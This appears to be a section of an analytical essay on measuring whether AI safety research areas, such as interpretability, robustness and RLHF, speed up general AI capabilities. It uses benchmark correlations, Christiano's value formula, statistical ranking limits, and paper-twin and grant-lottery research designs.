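In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside assessed each of twelve areas. They chose areas where they thought researchers could avoid externalities, so the list leaves out some of the areas most likely to produce them. The table gives ten of their judgements.

| Area | Expected effect of research on general capabilities |
|---|---|
| Power aversion (stopping AI systems from gaining more power than they need) | Negative, because it limits a model's options |
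| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | For images, negative or none; for text, training on trick examples written by people seems to help capabilities |
| Trojan detection | Unlikely to have any |
| Calibration | None by default |
| Anomaly detection | Especially easy to avoid |
| Transparency, including interpretability | None so far |
| Honesty | Easier to avoid than with truthfulness, but lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge |
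| Moral decision-making | Avoidable if researchers don't model task preferences |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Some approaches would make agents better at games in general |
| Automated moral philosophy | Could be high if researchers aim it badly |

The judgement on transparency is the easiest to check. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that transparency research was "not having any impact on capabilities research", but later that year the Stanford group used transparency work on induction heads to design H3. Their judgement also depended partly on how they defined the area. They conceded that studies of scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size and data, might advance capabilities, but they didn't count such studies as transparency research.

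Paul Christiano disagreed about several areas. He argued that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so any robustness research that works in practice makes those products more valuable. He thought the same of honesty research, because a company like Google would hesitate to release a system that confidently states falsehoods. He also thought the externalities of interpretability were often well above zero. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is not the same as general capability, and that he couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Much of this dispute is about whether "capability" means skill or usefulness, so they could rank an area differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

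Christiano also rejected the policy of avoiding all safety work that advances capabilities. He thought it would give up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays. As a rough guess, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He proposed judging research by a formula like this one:

$$\text{value} = S - X \times C$$

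Suppose a project's value is *S* − *XC*, where *S* is its safety progress, *C* is how much it speeds up capabilities, and *X* is the harm one unit of speedup does, measured in units of safety. Christiano preferred a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability to one with 1 unit of safety and none of capability. The first is worth 10 − *X* and the second is worth 1, so he is right if *X* is below 9.

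Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what matters in the end, but he didn't trust researchers to calculate it, because they work under competitive pressure and can talk themselves into almost anything. He wanted them to aim for minimal externalities as a rule. Researchers need to know which areas have externalities to follow his rule, and to use Christiano's formula they also need to know how large those externalities are and how much safety each area produces.

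### Ranking areas by test scores

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to replace such arguments with measurements. They listed plausible arguments for and against working on most of the areas they studied, and concluded that these arguments poorly predict how closely scores on an area's tests correlate with general capabilities.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, became each model's capability score. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant a safer model.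 A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Area | Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 62.1% |
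| Scalable oversight | QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 88.8% |
| | GPQA (hard science questions) | 77.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy (not echoing the user's opinion) | −66.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Calibration error | 20.1% |
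| Robustness | ANLI (trick questions about text) | 81.5% |
| | Three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Dangerous knowledge | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests were highly correlated with capability. They therefore group preference alignment, scalable oversight and truthfulness as highly correlated areas, and put bias, calibration and jailbreak resistance among the areas with lower correlations.

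But some areas contain both extremes. The ethics tests run from 82% to −67%, so the area's rank depends on which test represents it. The two calibration figures even come from the same models answering the same questions. The Brier score is an average squared error, and for yes-or-no predictions it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{(\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})}_{\text{shrinks as accuracy nears 100\%}}$$

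A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second has 0.24, where lower is better. The more accurate model therefore scores better, even though both are equally well calibrated.

*Safetywashing* also leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans, because these areas had no well-established tests. Hendrycks and Woodside had judged all three to have little or no effect on capabilities, so some of their most reassuring judgements went untested.

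Newer models have made the evidence less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, first found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its measure of misalignment across 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40. The margin of error on the last figure is wide enough that the change could be due to chance. A correlation based on a few dozen models can also depend heavily on which models are included.

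For resistance to jailbreaks, the audit's larger sample gave a correlation of +0.34, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.60. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations in 2024. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests and models differ, but they would rank jailbreak research differently. Some jailbreak tests have also become too easy to be informative. On one, 11 of 22 models refused every request.

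Tests with the same label may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 tests to see whether those that share a label rank models similarly. Capability tests mostly did, but for safety tests labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias", the correlations were often close to zero or negative. A concept like bias may have several unrelated parts, so low correlations don't make these bad tests. But if two "refusal" tests rank different models first, no single number can describe how refusal relates to capability.

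### Why a correlation doesn't show that research caused anything

Hendrycks and Woodside asked separately, for each area, how much general capability helps with the problem and how much work on the problem helps general capability. A correlation across finished models is mostly evidence about the first question, but ranking areas by their effect on general capability requires answering the second.

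A larger model does better on TruthfulQA because it has learned more facts. Without any research on truthfulness, larger models would still know more, and the correlation would probably look much the same. Ren and colleagues' figures support this reading, since MT-Bench scores correlate about as closely with training compute (79.8%) as with capability (78.7%).

The correlation can mislead in either direction. GPQA scores follow capability closely, but reporting a score doesn't improve a model. The score for dangerous knowledge falls steeply with capability, because a model with more general knowledge also has more knowledge of weapons. Research on removing such knowledge could still have a large externality, since the same technique might help developers correct a model's mistakes. Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads came from an area with no established test, and it still helped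 a capability team.

An investigator has to compare the same model with and without a safety method to measure the method's effect, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. The data from Ren and colleagues do support their main, narrower conclusion that when a safety score rises with capability, a company can raise it by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues also describe many scalable oversight methods as repackaged capability work, but they would need evidence about the methods themselves to show that.

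### Separable areas and comparable errors

An investigator could rank areas by counting documented transfers, meaning cases in which capability researchers took something useful from a safety paper, instead of using test scores. The investigator must first decide which area each case belongs to. RLHF could belong to research on human preferences or to scalable oversight, since Christiano meant it as a first step toward the latter. Constitutional AI could count as oversight or as work on preventing harmful answers. There are so few large cases that moving one to a different area can change which area comes first.

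The labels may also predict less than people expect. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds both research aimed at particular diseases and more basic biology. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), about 35% of disease-oriented grants led to patents, compared with 30% of the others. If two areas of AI safety differed by a similar amount, an investigator would need about 1,400 papers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

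Errors that affect every area equally don't change a ranking, but companies disclose unevenly, so equal errors are unlikely. Suppose area A has had 5 transfers and area B has had 10, and investigators can find 80% of A's but only 30% of B's. They will find 4 from A and 3 from B, and wrongly rank A above B. Dividing each count by its detection rate would fix this, but nobody has measured those rates for any area of AI safety.

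### How many cases would a ranking need?

Even with perfect records, chance can put two areas in the wrong order. Suppose that area A produces two major transfers per period on average and area B produces one, and that transfers happen independently of each other. The number in any one period then follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Here *λ* is the average number of transfers and *P(k)* is the chance of seeing exactly *k*. Area A has no transfers in 14% of periods, and area B has two or more in 26%. Adding up all the combinations gives the first row of this table. The other rows show the results for longer periods of observation.

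| Periods observed | Expected transfers, A and B | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| 5 | 10 and 5 | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| 9 | 18 and 9 | 95% | 2% | 3% |

If one area really produces twice as many transfers as another, an investigator would need an expected total of about 27 transfers from the two areas combined to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly. Only a handful of cases are well documented across all of AI safety. If each period lasts three years, nine periods would take 27 years, and the areas would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

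Chance can also make one area appear to lead when all have equal average rates. If five areas each average one transfer per period, at least one of them will have three or more in 34% of periods, and a reader might well conclude that this area is unusually risky.

Real cases aren't independent, so they are less informative than this calculation implies. For example, H3, Hyena and Based came from overlapping groups of researchers.

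An investigator could get much larger numbers by counting citations instead of uses, but in the invented example of two areas, the one with eight times as many capability citations had no more uses than the other. Even a ranking by the total value of uses could depend on whether an area happens to include one exceptional case.

### New areas, and the other half of the balance

Older areas have had more time to produce transfers. When Hendrycks and Woodside wrote their post, one paper on adversarial robustness already had more than 10,000 citations, while they knew of only a handful of people working on power aversion. A count of past transfers would make power aversion look harmless mainly because it was new. Dividing by the number of years or papers wouldn't fully correct for this, because an area's first few papers might contain the ideas that are easiest to reuse, or its methods might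 be useless outside the area until they mature.

An area's relation to capability can also change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct from general ability when its creators designed it to fool the models of the time. By 2024, scores on it followed general ability. A ranking that was once right about an area could therefore be wrong today.

Ranking areas only by how little they add to capabilities also favors research that nobody uses. Suppose that area A has produced 10 units of safety and 2 of capability, while area B has produced 1 unit of safety and no capability. In Christiano's formula, A is worth 10 − 2*X* and B is worth 1, so A is better if *X* is below 4.5. Someone who counts only capability gains would always choose B. But counting safety gains requires measuring them, and safety tests with the same label often rank the same models differently.

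### Comparing papers that report the same discovery

When capability researchers cite one area more than another, the reason could be the content of the papers or where they came from. Michaël Bikard separates these explanations by comparing "paper twins", which are separate papers reporting the same discovery made at about the same time. If inventors cite one twin more than the other, the discovery can't be the main reason for the difference.

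Bikard (2018), in *Made in academia*, used this to test whether inventors pay less attention to research from universities than to research from companies. He looked for twins by searching 42,106 articles in leading scientific journals for pairs of papers that other scientists always cited side by side, as people do when they think two teams deserve equal credit. Of the 720 pairs he found, 49 had one paper from a university and one from a company. Some of these pairs overlapped, so together they covered 39 discoveries described in 90 papers.

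The twin papers were very similar. They appeared 2.2 months apart on average, and for 24 of the 39 discoveries a journal had printed them back to back. Bikard also hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare the papers without knowing who had written them. University papers were somewhat more detailed, but the reviewers found no significant difference in clarity or practical emphasis.

He then examined 479 patents that could have cited either twin. In one case, a San Diego company developing obesity treatments cited a Millennium Pharmaceuticals paper about a gene involved in the condition, but not the Rockefeller University paper that reported the same finding. Overall, a patent was 23% less likely to cite the university paper than its twin from a company. Inventors told Bikard that when they cited only one twin, they cited the one that came to mind first.

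*Hubs as lampposts*, by Bikard and Marx, used the same method to study location. It compared 316 university papers on 147 discoveries and found that company patents were about 10% more likely to cite a paper if one of its authors worked in a centre of commercial research in that field. It found no such difference for university patents.

If AI companies also pay more attention to each other's papers than to university papers, a safety area in which Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot will get more citations from capability teams than one studied mainly at universities, even if its ideas are no more useful. A twin study in AI could measure this effect by comparing company and university papers that report the same result.

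Twins could also help estimate *D*, the share of a gain that depended on the safety paper. If a safety team and a capability team publish the same method within weeks of each other, *D* is close to zero. An area whose papers often have capability twins would therefore have smaller externalities than one would infer from its citations.

An investigator would need far more twins than anyone has collected in AI. Suppose a search of AI papers also found 720 pairs, and 4.2% of the papers in them were safety papers, the same rate as in the conference tracker. If the papers were paired at random, about 58 pairs would have exactly one safety paper, or about 12 for each of five areas. The real number would probably be lower, because a safety paper's twin is likely to be another safety paper.

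Existing lists of twins can't show how often safety papers have them. *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* (INSEAD Knowledge) describes a dataset of 10,927 pairs that Bikard has published. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the search method only finds papers that others have cited several times, and cited together, so it misses an unknown number of twins. Newer methods that compare papers by their position in the whole research network might find more. In *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports on one whose developers consider the most widely used citation measure unreliable for detecting simultaneous discoveries. But no search of published papers can find a twin that a company kept secret or that a team abandoned after someone else published first.

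### Following chance differences in funding

A second design starts with funding instead of papers. Comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones is misleading, because funders favour areas that already look promising. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) avoids this bias by using quirks in how the NIH awards grants.

At the NIH, committees organised by scientific topic score grant applications, and institutes organised mostly by disease fund them, starting with the best-ranked, until their money runs out. Success near the cut-off therefore depends partly on luck, such as how strong the institute's other applications were that year. As a result, some combinations of topic and disease receive more money than others of similar promise. Azoulay and colleagues compared the outcomes by linking grants to the papers they supported,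 and those papers to company patents.

They estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 company patents. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), which summarizes the same working paper, reports 3.1 extra patents within the research area that received the money. The net figure is presumably lower because some of the new patents replaced work the companies would otherwise have done elsewhere. The net figure is more useful for studying externalities.

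This design has a large advantage over tracing individual papers because areas that narrowly missed out on funding show roughly what would have happened without the money, so nobody has to guess *D* for each paper. It also measures the effect of a whole body of research at once, which avoids counting the same gain more than once when several papers are credited with it.

To repeat this comparison in AI safety, an investigator would need a funder's records of every application near the cut-off, including rejected ones, with scores and research areas. A funder could make the comparison more reliable by choosing among borderline applications by lottery. The investigator would also need to check whether rejected applicants did the same research with other funding, and to find a substitute for patents, since much of what AI companies learn never becomes public.

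Grant funding for safety research is also small. The National Science Foundation's programme for safe learning systems was worth $20 million. Even if safety grants led to capability gains as often as NIH grants lead to patents, $20 million would produce only four or five gains, too few to rank two areas with any confidence, let alone twelve. The results also wouldn't apply to safety research inside AI companies, which don't depend on grants.

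### Claims the evidence can and can't support

A single good case is enough to refute the claim that an area has no externalities, even without a complete list of cases or an estimate of how many remain hidden. H3 is such a case for interpretability, at least if improving an experimental model design counts as a capability gain, and InstructGPT is one for human feedback if usefulness counts.

The evidence can also limit claims about particular papers. The published comparison of hybrid models is consistent with only a small gain from H3's new layer, so Anthropic's paper can have contributed only a small gain through that layer, even if it deserves full credit for it. The evidence can probably also distinguish between areas whose effects differ greatly. Research on human feedback has so far done more to make commercial AI useful than trojan detection has, and only a very large hidden transfer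 from trojan detection would reverse that. But estimates of RLHF's effect range from a day to two months, so the size of even this difference can't be reliably estimated.

A lack of known transfers doesn't show that an area is harmless. An area that averages one major transfer per period will have none in 37% of periods, and one that averages three will have none in 5%. Trojan detection may well deserve its good reputation, but its lack of known transfers only weakly supports that reputation.

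The evidence also can't justify a fixed penalty for every proposal from an area. Interpretability includes a paper that inspired a new layer and many that no capability team seems to have used. A funder who wants to limit externalities would learn more by asking what a project will produce, and whether a capability team could use it to train a better model, than by checking how its area ranks.
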